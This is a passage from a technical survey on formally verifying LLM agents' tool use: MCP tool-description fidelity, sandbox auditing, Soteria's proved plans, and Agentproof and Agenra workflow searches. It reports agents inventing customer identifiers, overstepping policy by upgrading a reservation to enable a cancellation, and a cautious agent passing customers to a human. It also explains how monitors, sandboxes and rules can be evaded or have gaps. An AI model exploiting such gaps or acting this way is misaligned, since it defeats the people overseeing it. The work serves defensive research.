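An engineer working only from the description would leave out the last effect. If no other tool sends files anywhere, `sent-outside` is false in every reachable state, so the model checker reports that the rule holds. That result is correct for the model, but the model doesn't match the tool the agent will use. If the engineer restores the effect, the checker finds a counterexample with one action, converting a confidential file.

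The engineer could fix the model by adding a precondition that the file is not confidential. The real tool would still accept confidential files, so a program between the agent and the tool would have to enforce the condition.

A description can also contain a precondition that the code lacks. Another tool in the study submits orders to a financial exchange. According to its description, the user must approve each order first, but the code submits the order immediately. A model based on that description would rule out unapproved orders, which the real tool permits. The waterworks model had the reverse fault, since its "close" action lacked the condition on the pump.

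A tool can be unsafe even when its description matches its code. The study includes a database tool described as running "safe" queries, though its code runs any query and saves the changes. Deleting the word "safe" would remove the mismatch, but the tool would still be dangerous. Engineers therefore need both the fidelity check and the requirement check, and the requirement check is of little use until the fidelity check has passed.

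### Inferring capabilities before deployment

An auditor can list what a server is able to do instead of judging whether its description is true. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a program for this called mcp-sec-audit. It searches a server's code and tool specifications using a rulebook of words and code patterns, each linked to a capability. For example, in Python code, `subprocess.run` indicates that the server can run commands, and `open(..., 'w')` indicates that it can write files.

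The program can also run the server in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where the server can do no lasting damage. There the program calls the tools with hostile inputs while a monitor records the files they open, the commands they run and the network connections they make. The program calculates a risk score by adding up the capabilities it has found, weighted by severity and confidence, and recommends restrictions such as read-only access to certain folders.

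Huang and colleagues tested it on two collections of known problems:

| Test | What the program examined | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications from a benchmark of attacks through tool descriptions | Text only | 367 of 491 |
| Deliberately vulnerable servers in Python | Code | 2 of 2 |
| Deliberately vulnerable servers in JavaScript | Code | 0 of 7 |
| All nine vulnerable servers | Behaviour in the sandbox | 9 of 9 |

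The program's code analysis doesn't support JavaScript, yet it gave those seven servers a score of 0.0, which a reader could mistake for a clean result. A reader could misread a negative PDVer test in the same way when the planner stops without finding an unsafe plan.

Huang and colleagues tested no harmless servers in the sandbox, so a program that flagged everything would have matched their perfect result of nine out of nine. Five of the servers got the same score, 60.7, although one had malicious tools and another had outdated software packages. The score may largely reflect activity common to all five, such as starting up.

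Even an accurate list of capabilities is much coarser than a set of PDDL effects. "Can write files" doesn't specify which files, or under what conditions. But the list can still expose an omission in a tool's description. If the PDF converter's description mentions no outside service and the auditor detects the converter opening a network connection, an engineer has a reason to read the code.

### Tools that change after the check

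The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's list of tools to change at any time, whereas NASA's engineers could freeze a planning model before launch. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a server that supports change notices send one when its list changes. The list may also depend on the caller's permissions, so an auditor with narrower permissions than the agent might never see the most dangerous tool.

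These notices cover only the list. If a server's operator changes a tool's code but not its specification, the client receives the same text as before. A client could store a digital fingerprint of each specification and block any tool whose fingerprint changes, but this would catch only edited descriptions, not edited code. Engineers can keep a server on the user's computer at a set software version, but they can't do this for a remote server that someone else runs. By Afsar's count, 49.7% of servers in the registry were available only remotely in August 2026.

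Afsar also cites a study by G. Bharti, who followed 19,099 servers for 89 days and found that the descriptions changed on only 8.6% of them. The tools themselves may still have changed. If developers update the code but not the description, a specification that was accurate at the time of the audit gradually becomes wrong.

*ProbeID* (2026) proposes testing behaviour instead. An engineer makes a set of test calls to the approved tool in a freshly reset sandbox and records its answers. Later, the same calls should give the same answers. In some of the experiments, the approved tool and a substitute had identical specifications, so only their behaviour could distinguish them. One of these tools returned a secret to callers with a valid password. As the paper acknowledges, a substitute that accepted one extra password, known only to an attacker, would match the original on every test call that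 didn't use that password.

### What each kind of fidelity check can miss

Reading code can reveal behaviour that no test triggers, but an automatic analysis may not follow every call. DCIChecker, for example, stops after three levels. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) identifies between seven and nine groups of causes for missed calls in each of three established general-purpose analysers for Java. One cause is code that works out the name of the function to call only while it is running. The analysed code may also differ from the code in use. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which tested servers on the public internet, warns that a server in use may differ substantially from its registry entry. If a tool sends data to an outside company for processing, as the PDF converter does, the analysis does not cover what happens to the data there.

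A sandbox avoids the problem of hidden calls by observing what the program does. But it covers only the inputs that somebody tried, and the server has to run. Of Afsar's 400 randomly chosen servers, 37.5% failed to start properly and another 13.3% needed login details. A tool that books flights may reveal little about its behaviour without a real account, but testing it with one could book real flights. A malicious server might also detect the test and act harmlessly until it ends.

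Language models can compare prose with code, which neither of the other methods does, but the wording of the question affects the answer. On the 400 tools that Yutao Shi and colleagues checked by hand, a prompt asking whether the description and code were consistent found only 47% of the mismatches. A prompt asking whether they were inconsistent found all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. Asking both ways and resolving disagreements worked much better, though the sample favoured this combination because its verdicts had been used to select the tools. The consistency prompt alone found 92% of the mismatches that the researchers had planted, so real ones seem to be harder to notice. Language models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dates from 2025, may do better, but they would still be unable to judge code they don't have.

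Engineers can enforce some properties instead of relying on a tool's description. The Model Context Protocol maintainers advise anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data to use network controls or a sandbox rather than a hint. If the company blocks the PDF converter's network access, the conversion fails, and a model without the `sent-outside` effect becomes correct for that tool. The block stays in place even if the operator changes the code. But it protects only against effects that someone thought to block, and a tool that legitimately needs the network can't work without it. For such a tool, engineers need a more precise statement of what each call may do, such as Soteria's formal contracts. They also have to consider what the tool could do in combination with the agent's other tools, which is the kind of problem Agenra and Agentproof search for.

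## Soteria: tool contracts and plans proved before execution

An MCP tool specification has no field for a precondition or an effect. A *tool contract* fills part of this gap by attaching a formal precondition and postcondition to a tool. Soteria, a system from Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, uses such contracts to check a language model's plan before the agent calls any tool. But contracts and rules exclude only the dangers somebody has identified, so engineers first need a way to look for dangers.

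### From hazards to rules

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a method that safety engineers use for aircraft and self-driving cars. STPA treats an accident as a failure to control a system rather than a chain of broken parts (*RL-STPA*, 2026). This suits agents because tools that each work correctly can still cause harm in combination. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards behind them, and draw a diagram of what controls what. They then look for control actions that could lead to a hazard, work out why those actions might happen, and write requirements to prevent them.

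The example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, update an event and send email. A user who already has a noon meeting with a colleague, Bob, books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time. The user agrees to move the meeting, and the agent's email about the change reveals the appointment, even though no tool has malfunctioned and there is no attacker.

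Doshi and colleagues list the people the agent affects and what each of them values, and turn those values into possible losses. From the losses they derive requirements in English, and then specifications that software can enforce:

| Loss | Requirement | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| The user's private information leaks | Emails give only the essential details of an event, unless the user authorises more | Event details are private to non-attendees, anything derived from them is at least as private, and no email contains data private to its recipient |
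| Attendees learn of a change too late | The agent promptly notifies the other attendees | One email to every attendee directly follows each update |

The privacy specification restricts where data can flow, and the notification specification restricts the order of calls. A program outside the agent would intercept each call. Depending on the rule, it could block the call, require a further one, allow it without asking, or ask the user. The program needs labels to recognise private data, so Doshi and colleagues want MCP servers to label each tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and how far to trust its output. These labels could be wrong, as tool descriptions can be.

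Rules can also conflict. One cautious option in the paper would block all email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, and another rule requires an email for every update, so under both rules it could never move a meeting. Doshi and colleagues checked their own policies for this kind of problem with Alloy, a tool that searches logical models for counterexamples. Alloy found leaks without the policies but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants. However, Alloy searches sequences only up to a chosen length, and the researchers had not yet built the program that would intercept real calls.

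### Contracts and policy rules

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) defines a two-part contract for each tool *a*. The precondition Pₐ restricts the inputs, and the postcondition Qₐ relates the inputs to the result. For example, a payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number.

A contract covers one call and ignores everything that happened before it. Soteria therefore has separate *policy rules*, which are logical formulas about the whole sequence of calls. The main example comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the airline's policy warns twice that the booking software does not check its own cancellation rules. One of those rules is that the agent may cancel a reservation only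 after confirming that the customer has not yet flown any part of it:

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true

In words, for every call c that cancels a reservation, there is an earlier call c′ to the tool that checks for flown flights, with the same reservation number (rid) and the result "true". Other rules can require that a value come from a particular source. For example, a refund must be based on an amount from an earlier lookup, so the language model cannot make up the amount.

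These rules refer to past calls, whereas a PDDL precondition refers to the present state. A rule can therefore be met when the matching precondition is not, if the state changes after the check. Suppose the waterworks' rule let the agent close the valve only after a check had found the pump off. The sequence "open, check pump, start, close" satisfies this rule but closes the valve on a running pump. An engineer would have to add that no "start" may come between the check and "close". Even that would not cover an operator who starts the pump by hand.

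### A cancellation plan without the flown-flight check

Soteria's planner is a language model. It writes each plan as a *guarded transition system*, a set of states connected by transitions. A transition can call one tool and has a guard, like the steps in the Spin version of the EO-1 model. He and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants to cancel a reservation, under a simplified policy that allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking:

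| State | Known on arrival | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up | The reservation number is valid | Get the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Also: the reservation's details | Compute the hours since booking | Check rules |
| Check rules | Also: the hours since booking | none | Cancel if hours ≤ 24, otherwise Not permitted |
| Cancel | Also: hours ≤ 24 | Cancel the reservation | Done |

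The plan never checks for flown flights. The booking software would still carry out the cancellation.

The second column shows how the verifier carries facts from one state to the next. Let Σ(s) be everything known on arrival at state s. If a transition has guard g and calls tool a with inputs v and result r, then the next state starts with

Σ(s) ∧ g ∧ Qₐ(v, r).

The tool's return value is unknown during verification, so the verifier assumes only what the postcondition guarantees. When several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their facts with "or", because the plan could reach that state through any of them.

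Soteria then generates *verification conditions*, logical statements that together imply that the plan is correct. It passes them to Dafny, a program that tries to prove such statements automatically. Dafny must prove three things:

1. *Every call satisfies its contract.* For each call, Σ(s) ∧ g must imply Pₐ(v).
2. *The plan cannot get stuck.* At least one guard must be true in every situation that Σ(s) allows. Here the guards are "hours ≤ 24" and "hours > 24", which cover every case. If the second were "hours > 25", a booking made 24.5 hours ago would have nowhere to go. Σ(s) must also be possible to satisfy, which rules out vacuous results.
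3. *Every route obeys every policy rule.* For this, the verifier keeps a log of the calls on each route, with their order, inputs and results, and a record of which results contributed to each variable. It tests the rules at every final state.

The example plan fails the third test. On the route to "Done", the log contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights, so the c′ that the rule requires does not exist. Dafny reports the failure, and Soteria returns it to the language model with the name of the broken rule. The rule also requires the check to return "true", so the corrected plan has to add the missing call and stop if it finds a flown flight.

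The language model has up to eight retries. If they run out, Soteria uses the plan for which it could prove the most. To make planning easier, He and colleagues prepare verified *sub-plans* for standard procedures such as cancelling or refunding. Each has its own contract, so a larger plan can use it like a tool. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 rounds of planning ended in a fully verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 without sub-plans.

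A proof of this kind covers more than a VAL replay because it includes every branch and every result the contracts allow, but it applies to only one plan. Agenra and Agentproof search the other workflows that the same tools permit.

### Checking whole plans and blocking single calls

The language model that carries out the plan can depart from it. In the tested mode, the model sees the remaining steps as a flowchart but chooses its own calls. A monitor therefore checks each proposed call together with the record so far, and blocks the call if it would break a contract's precondition or a policy rule. A stricter mode allows only the next steps of a fully verified plan.

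A monitor like this could work without a plan, but it would often act too late. In one airline task, an agent without Soteria upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it without checking for flown flights. A monitor could have blocked the cancellation, but only after the upgrade had gone through. A check of the whole plan would have found the missing step before either call. Some rules also require a later action, such as the office-task rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it. The write itself breaks no rule, so a check on single calls would allow it, but a plan that never reads the file back fails verification.

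Dantas and colleagues argue for checking whole plans partly because of a result from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. They attribute this to agents finding other unsafe routes, but rate the certainty of the evidence as very low because it comes from one study.

That study, Sah, Sah and colleagues' *The Verifier Tax* (2026), doesn't show that blocking caused the low rate. It used two small language models, and the same model acted as both agent and verifier. The 94% figure is for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. But hardly any tasks were both safe and correct even when nothing was blocking the agent's calls:

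| Model and tasks | Correct: no verifier | Correct: with verifier | Safe and correct: no verifier | Safe and correct: with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Most of the violations were invented identifiers. In one retail task without a verifier, the user hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the software accepted it. Sah and colleagues' audit found invented identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations. That rate would be hard to explain if the verifier had blocked 94% of the same violations, so the two figures probably count different things. Blocking made little difference to whether agents finished their tasks.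 Across both models, agents completed 18.7% of tasks in which the verifier rejected a call and nothing else went wrong, compared with 21.3% of tasks with no rejections or other problems.

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) offers better evidence. It compares a guard that checks only calls that change data with a verifier that follows the whole procedure and tells the agent which step comes next. Both rely on a language model rather than proofs. On telecom support tasks, which often prescribe a fixed sequence of diagnostic steps, GPT-5.4 alone succeeded in all four attempts on 19% of tasks, compared with 20% with the guard and 61% with the step-by-step verifier. On retail tasks, where order matters less, the results were 60%, 61% and 61%. Guiding the whole procedure seems to help most when mistakes can happen before the call that a guard would check.

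### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and on 43 tasks with files, documents and command lines from a benchmark called Toolathlon. They compared it with an agent that had no safeguards and with three systems that check calls at run time: NeMo Guardrails, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. The table gives the success rate of the best alternative, followed by Soteria's:

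| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50% → 60% | 36% → 62% | 30% → 70% | 56% → 88% |
| Retail | 20% → 35% | 39% → 46% | 32% → 56% | 47% → 90% |
| Toolathlon | 2% → 12% | 2% → 16% | 5% → 9% | 12% → 19% |

The average over the twelve combinations rose from 27% to 47%. Every task was free of violations with Soteria, compared with at most 93% of tasks with the other systems.

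The perfect score is less impressive than the gain in success. He and colleagues counted violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor should score at or near 100%. The Deep Space 1 testers wrote separate requirements to avoid this circularity. An agent can also score high by doing very little. With GPT-5.4-mini on Toolathlon, AgentSpec reached its 93% while the agent completed 2% of the tasks and had no successes.

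Some of Soteria's gain came from getting a cautious agent to act. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 made the required change in 57% of the retail tasks that needed one, and it passed 23 customers to a human. Its completion rate, including tasks with violations, was 53.5%. In *Claude Opus 4.6 vs 4.5 Benchmarks (Explained)*, the software company Vellum lists 91.9% for the same model on the retail tasks, slightly above Soteria's 90.4%. The conditions differed, and He and colleagues ran the models at low reasoning effort, so a better-configured agent might gain less from Soteria.

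On Toolathlon, Soteria had an advantage with the two Claude models only because tasks with violations counted as failures. Task completion fell from 30% with no safeguards to 19% with Soteria for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 16% to 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Soteria's lead over AgentSpec in the table for the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini also shrank when the test was repeated. Over five runs with only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

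He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With sub-plans too | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With the monitor too | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

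Verification alone removed few violations, presumably because the agent could depart from the verified plan. The monitor made the largest difference. The experiment did not test the monitor with an unverified plan, so it cannot show how much the proofs add once a monitor is running.

Soteria is expensive in conversations because it writes a new plan at each turn. An airline task cost about 13 cents with GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 3 or 4 cents for the alternatives, and 80 cents with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 32 to 34. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and with Claude Opus 4.6 Soteria cost 43 cents per task, less than half as much as the alternatives, because the agent wasted fewer steps.

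### What the proofs assume

Dafny verifies each plan against the contracts and rules, but nothing proves that the contracts and rules themselves are right. A language model drafts them from the policy document and the tool definitions, and people then correct them by hand.

If a contract's postcondition guarantees too little, good plans become harder to prove, but bad plans do not become provable. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) finds that language models tend to write such incomplete postconditions. A postcondition that guarantees too much is dangerous because Dafny's proof can then rely on something false. A precondition that requires too little lets a bad call past both Dafny and the monitor.

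The monitor can detect some false postconditions, but only after the tool has acted. It compares each tool's result with the contract, and if they disagree, Soteria stops the task because the plan's proof relied on a false assumption. The comparison covers only what the tool returns, so the PDF converter that secretly uploaded its input would pass if it returned Markdown text as its contract specified.

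Records of tool calls can improve the drafts. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, gave a language model each tool's documentation and examples of the state before and after a call. In a test with 100 artificial tools, 98% of tasks succeeded when a program used the resulting contracts to choose which tools to show an agent, compared with 99% when it used correct contracts. But most of the examples came from successful runs, so missing preconditions can go unnoticed, as they can in models learned from demonstrations.

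Draft policy rules also need checking. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model extract rules from the same airline and retail policies, and found structural faults in 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules. One rule required authentication before any action, including the lookups that perform the authentication, so it would have blocked every action. Their program catches such faults by comparing each rule with the tools' input formats, but it cannot check whether a workable rule matches the policy's meaning.

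For that, He and colleagues did a coverage review, checking each policy clause by clause to make sure that every rule about changing data had at least one formula if the record of tool calls was enough to enforce it. The review took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 formulas in total. While later auditing the test results, they corrected some formulas and added others that the review had missed.

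A formula can omit part of the clause it encodes. The airline compensates each passenger $100 for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One published formula accepts either amount, and another requires that the flight be cancelled or delayed, but neither links the amount to the reason. An agent could therefore pay three passengers $300 for a delay instead of $150. The formula for cancellations has a similar gap, since it accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup listed as business class. The agent that upgraded a reservation in order to cancel it would have satisfied this formula if it had looked the reservation up again after the upgrade.

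The review also left out rules that depend on the conversation. The airline policy printed in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) requires the agent to list the details of any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" from the customer. None of the 24 airline formulas covers this, because the customer's answer is not a tool call. An agent could change a booking without permission and still score 100%. Yu and colleagues include the customer's messages in their checks and count violations with a separately written set of rules that covers confirmation. By that count, their system reduced violations on the airline tasks from 66.3% of data-changing calls to 2.6%.

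Soteria's retail rules have the same gap in checking identity. The authentication formula requires only that a customer lookup come before any change to an order, so the search for "John Doe" would satisfy it even though the customer never gave that name.

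## Agenra and Agentproof: searching the workflows an agent's tools allow

Soteria proves that a single plan obeys an agent's rules, whereas a check of a planner's domain model covers every plan the model permits. The closest counterpart for an agent is to check whether any sequence of calls allowed by its tools and the rules on their use can reach a forbidden state.

The number of possible sequences grows quickly. Ten tools allow 10⁶ = 1,000,000 sequences of six calls. If each tool accepts only three different arguments, the agent has 30 possible calls at every step and 30⁶ = 729 million sequences. Model checkers for planning models save work by merging sequences that end in the same state, but this helps less with agents because their rules often depend on what happened earlier. For example, two sequences may leave an airline's booking system in the same state even though only one includes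 the required check for flights already flown, so the search has to track them separately.

### Fixed workflows and free agents

*From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes two ways of building agents. In graph-based frameworks such as LangGraph, the developer defines the steps and the permitted transitions between them, and a function picks the next step where the path branches. On platforms such as OpenClaw, the language model selects each next step, and the developer fixes settings such as which tools are available.

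A fixed workflow is much easier to search. If every step has at most two possible successors, there are at most 2⁶ = 64 routes of six transitions. But if an agent can call any tool at any time, a search for a route to the refund tool that skips the approval step succeeds at once, because the agent can call the refund tool first. Apart from the language model's own judgement, only a program that checks each call could stop it, so the search has to include that program.

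Barke and Murali (2026) also point out in *Agents as Software* that an agent may revise its memory, instructions or generated code as it works, so the agent that engineers checked may not be the one that acts later. They suggest overestimating the set of states the agent might be in and flagging any path on which a high-impact action becomes available too early, such as a refund before the shop has received the returned goods. Such a warning means the configuration permits a bad execution, whether or not any language model would choose it. Open-goal model checking applies the same standard to planning models.

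### Agentproof: can the agent reach a tool without approval?

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks agents with fixed workflows. Its program, published in March 2026, reads the workflow from code written for LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google ADK, so developers don't have to translate it by hand into a model checker's language. For one eight-step email workflow, that translation took about 60 lines.

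The program produces a *workflow graph*, in which arrows show the permitted transitions between steps. Each step has a type, such as a language-model call, a tool call, a router that picks a branch, or a human step. Some checks detect broken workflows. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step. Agentproof reports the route from the start to the drafting step, where the agent gets stuck.

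Another check is about safety. Suppose a shop's agent sends large refunds to a manager and pays small ones directly:

- start → classify → router → manager → pay refund
- start → classify → router → pay refund

Agentproof tests whether the agent can pay a refund without approval by deleting every human step and searching from the start. The search still reaches the payment by the direct route, which is the counterexample. If the developer removes that route, deleting the manager's step cuts off the payment and the check passes. The check's running time is proportional to the number of steps and transitions.

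A pass means that every route to the payment goes through the manager's step, but not that the manager agreed. The check would still pass if the developer had connected the manager's "reject" branch to the payment by mistake, or if the workflow could loop back after one approval and pay again.

### Combining the graph with a rule

Agentproof turns each rule about order into a small automaton and runs it in step with the graph, much as a model checker does with a temporal formula. One published rule, `tool:draft_email -> F tool:human_review`, requires a human review after the agent drafts an email and before it drafts another. Its automaton has three states: idle, waiting for a review, and violated.

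Suppose that a router can send the agent back to drafting without a review. The search then finds this route:

| Step | State of the automaton after the step |
|---|---|
| Start | idle |
| Draft email | waiting |
| Router | waiting |
| Draft email | violated |

The search explores pairs of a workflow step and an automaton state. A graph with 12 steps and an automaton with two states form at most 24 pairs, so the search can finish and cover routes of every length, including routes with loops.

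Xavier and colleagues' proof for this type of rule has a gap. They state that if the automaton never reaches "violated", a review follows every draft before the next draft. But a workflow that drafts one email and then ends leaves the automaton in "waiting", so the workflow passes without a review. The published automaton doesn't handle this case, though the program may handle it separately, since it flagged a missing review in one of the test workflows.

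The rule language also can't require one step to come before another, which safety rules often need. Another published rule, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, is meant to ensure that someone approves each software deployment, but an approval after the deployment satisfies it. To require approval first, an engineer would write ¬deploy U approve, like the waterworks formula ¬running U open, but the grammar doesn't allow that negation. The test that deletes human steps can check the order when the approval is a human step, but not for a rule such as the airline's, where one tool call must precede another.

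### Results on 18 workflows

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps, which they wrote themselves. They deliberately included typical faults, so the results measure whether Agentproof finds known faults, not how common faults are. It found all the structural faults, which were in five of the workflows. In one of these, a group of brainstorming agents could never stop.

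A weaker check, which tests only whether the graph contains a human step anywhere, found none in ten workflows. The paper gives no results on these workflows for the check that follows each route to a sensitive tool. It reports 75% precision for the weaker check, with one false alarm, which implies only three clear faults. The other six workflows must be ones the researchers labelled "arguable", where an agent with a low-risk task may not need human approval.

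The researchers also wrote 15 rules and compared the search with 180 randomly generated runs. For rules that forbid a tool or require a later step, the search found every violation that appeared in the runs and one that did not. All 15 rules fitted the rule language, but the same team designed both. The structural checks were fast, taking about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 steps.

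### What the workflow graph leaves out

The graph records which step can follow which, but not the conditions for taking a branch. Agentproof treats every branch as possible, so it doesn't miss any route in the graph, but it may report routes that the real conditions rule out. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

The graph can be wrong. In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof recognises human steps by looking for "human" in their names. A step called "manager_approval" would therefore count as a language-model call and cause a false alarm. The opposite error is more dangerous because it could hide an unsafe route. For example, a step called "humanize_text", which only rewrites a message, could count as human approval. The researchers plan to use LangGraph's own markers for interruptions instead. If a framework lets the agent add steps during a run, the earlier check no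 longer applies to the new graph.

Agentproof also omits tool arguments and data. It can establish that a review comes before an email, but not who receives the email or what it contains. *AgentFlow* (2026) adds some of this information by tracking the flow of data as well as the order of steps. It can then look for cases where text from a prompt may influence the arguments of a sensitive tool.

### Agenra: searching with the code that enforces the rules

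*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) deals with agents that choose their own tool calls. It provides a language for writing rules and a monitor that checks each call against them before the tool runs. Engineers can also use the monitor's code before deployment to search for sequences of calls that the rules allow but shouldn't.

The main example is an agent that has to email a public version of a private report to Alice, once. It has six tools:

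| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Read | Fetches the report, which has the label "confidential" |
| Sanitize | Keeps only the approved fields and labels the result "public" |
| Lookup | Fetches Alice's record from a directory |
| Extract | Takes the address from the record |
| Other | Fetches unrelated text from an untrusted source |
| Send | Emails a text to an address |

The text must be public and come from Sanitize, and the address must match the one in the directory. The agent can try to send only once, even if the mail service fails. In the full version, a reviewer must also have approved that exact call.

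The search replaces the real tools with a list of possible results. At each point, it tries every call with every combination of earlier results as arguments, and each listed result of that call. It also tries the reviewer's possible approvals. It passes each attempt to the monitor's own code and continues only from those the code allows. Each allowed call or approval counts as one event, and the search stops at a chosen number of events, k.

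The monitor's core is written in Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs, and Shivakumar and colleagues used Lean to prove a property of the search. If R is the set of states that a finished search has found, then

s ∈ R ⟺ the model can reach s from the initial state in at most k events.

From left to right, this means that every violation the search reports can happen in the model (soundness), and from right to left, that the search finds every violation within k events (completeness). The Spin search of the Earth Observing-1 model could not guarantee completeness, because it was partial and could skip states.

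Using the monitor's own code also avoids a weakness of Shrinah and Eder's experiments, which relied on an unverified translation of a planning model into Spin's language. The monitor still relies on an unverified Python program, which translates the engineer's rules for the Lean core and passes calls between the core and the tools.

### The verdicts

An engineer gives the search a definition of a bad state and a definition of a useful one. For the report, a state is bad if the agent has sent an email that breaks any of the requirements, and useful if it has delivered the report properly. The search then returns one of these results:

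| Result | What the search found |
|---|---|
| Violation | A sequence that reaches a bad state |
| Bounded safe | No bad state within k events, and at least one useful state |
| Vacuous | No bad state within k events, but no useful state either |
| Unsupported | The input uses something the search can't handle |
| Inconclusive | The search ran out of time or reached its size limit, or an error occurred |

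Without the "vacuous" verdict, a set of rules that blocked every email would look safe. With PDVer, a planner that stopped without an answer could be mistaken for one that had proved there was no unsafe plan. Separating "inconclusive" from "bounded safe" prevents this mistake.

The report example is vacuous with a limit of four or five events, because the agent can't finish in so few. It needs six: Read, Sanitize, Lookup, Extract, the reviewer's approval, and Send. Read must come before Sanitize and Lookup before Extract, but the two pairs can interleave, which gives six correct orders. With a limit of six, the verdict is "bounded safe".

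Shivakumar and colleagues then raised the number of permitted sends from one to two:

| Permitted sends | Limit on events | States examined | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 66,575 | 0.8 seconds | Bounded safe |
| 1 | 8 | 12,334,711 | 154 seconds | Bounded safe |
| 2 | 8 | 12,334,747 | 159 seconds | Violation |

In the violation, the agent gets a second approval and sends a second email. The shortest way to do this appears to take eight events: the four preparation steps, then approval, send, approval and send. If so, a search limited to six or seven events would have classified the altered rules as "bounded safe" even though they permit a second email. The change added only 36 states to more than 12 million, so random testing could easily have missed it.

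When the search reports a violation, the researchers replay it on the real tools to check that the listed results can occur together. The replays reproduced every violation they reported.

### How far the search can go

Allowing two more events made the search about 185 times as large. If that growth continued, a limit of ten events would require examining about 2.3 billion states, which would take around eight hours. The search doesn't merge sequences that end in the same state, because the rules can depend on the whole history. An earlier version, which kept every state in memory, reached its limit of 250,000 states at seven events and returned "inconclusive". The newer version keeps only the current branch in memory and uses about 35 megabytes, but it still has to examine every state.

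In a separate test with a limit of only 2,000 states, the search could handle fewer events when there were more data sources. It could not finish for six or more events with four sources, or for five or more with eight.

Agentproof can search thousands of steps in a fraction of a second because its graph contains little detail. Agenra tracks the actual values in each call and can handle only a few calls. Dantas and colleagues, whose main literature search ended in May 2026, found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable, captured the meaning of the rules, and still let the agent do its work.

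For some properties, a proof can replace the search. In Agenra, the result of a call is at least as confidential as its most confidential input, unless it comes from a trusted tool such as Sanitize. So if the rules allow the agent to send only public data, no email can contain anything derived from the private report unless it has passed through Sanitize. This can be proved one call at a time, so it holds for any number of calls in any order, much like an invariant proved from a PDDL model's action schemas. The proof assumes that the tools declare everything they read and that Sanitize removes the private fields. Shivakumar and colleagues proved a restricted form of this result for the monitor's actual code.

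### A more generous permission can break a workflow

Engineers often change an agent's permissions after checking them, and such changes can have surprising effects. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that may delete file A once and file B once. The monitor goes through the permissions in order and uses up the first that fits:

1. Delete B, once.
2. Delete A, once.

The agent can delete A and then B. If an engineer widens the first permission to "delete A or B, once", the monitor uses up that permission when the agent deletes A, and nothing is left for B. The wider permission therefore blocks a legitimate workflow. It also lets the agent delete A twice, which the original rules forbade.

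Agenra has a separate check for changes like this, which tries to prove that the new rules still allow every sequence the old ones did. In a test on 51 changes written by the researchers, it approved all 21 that kept every workflow and none of the 30 that broke one. Checking a change usually takes about a tenth of a second, and the proof has no step limit. But passing the check doesn't establish that a change is safe. For example, a change that permits two sends instead of one passes because every old workflow still works, so engineers still need the search for forbidden sequences.

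### FAOPs: a step limit that covers every run

A search with a step limit can still cover every possible run if the workflow has a known maximum length. *FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026) proposes a format for agent workflows in which every loop has a maximum number of repetitions and no workflow can call itself. A workflow with four single steps and a three-step loop that repeats at most five times can then take at most 4 + 3 × 5 = 19 steps, so a search of 19 steps covers every run.

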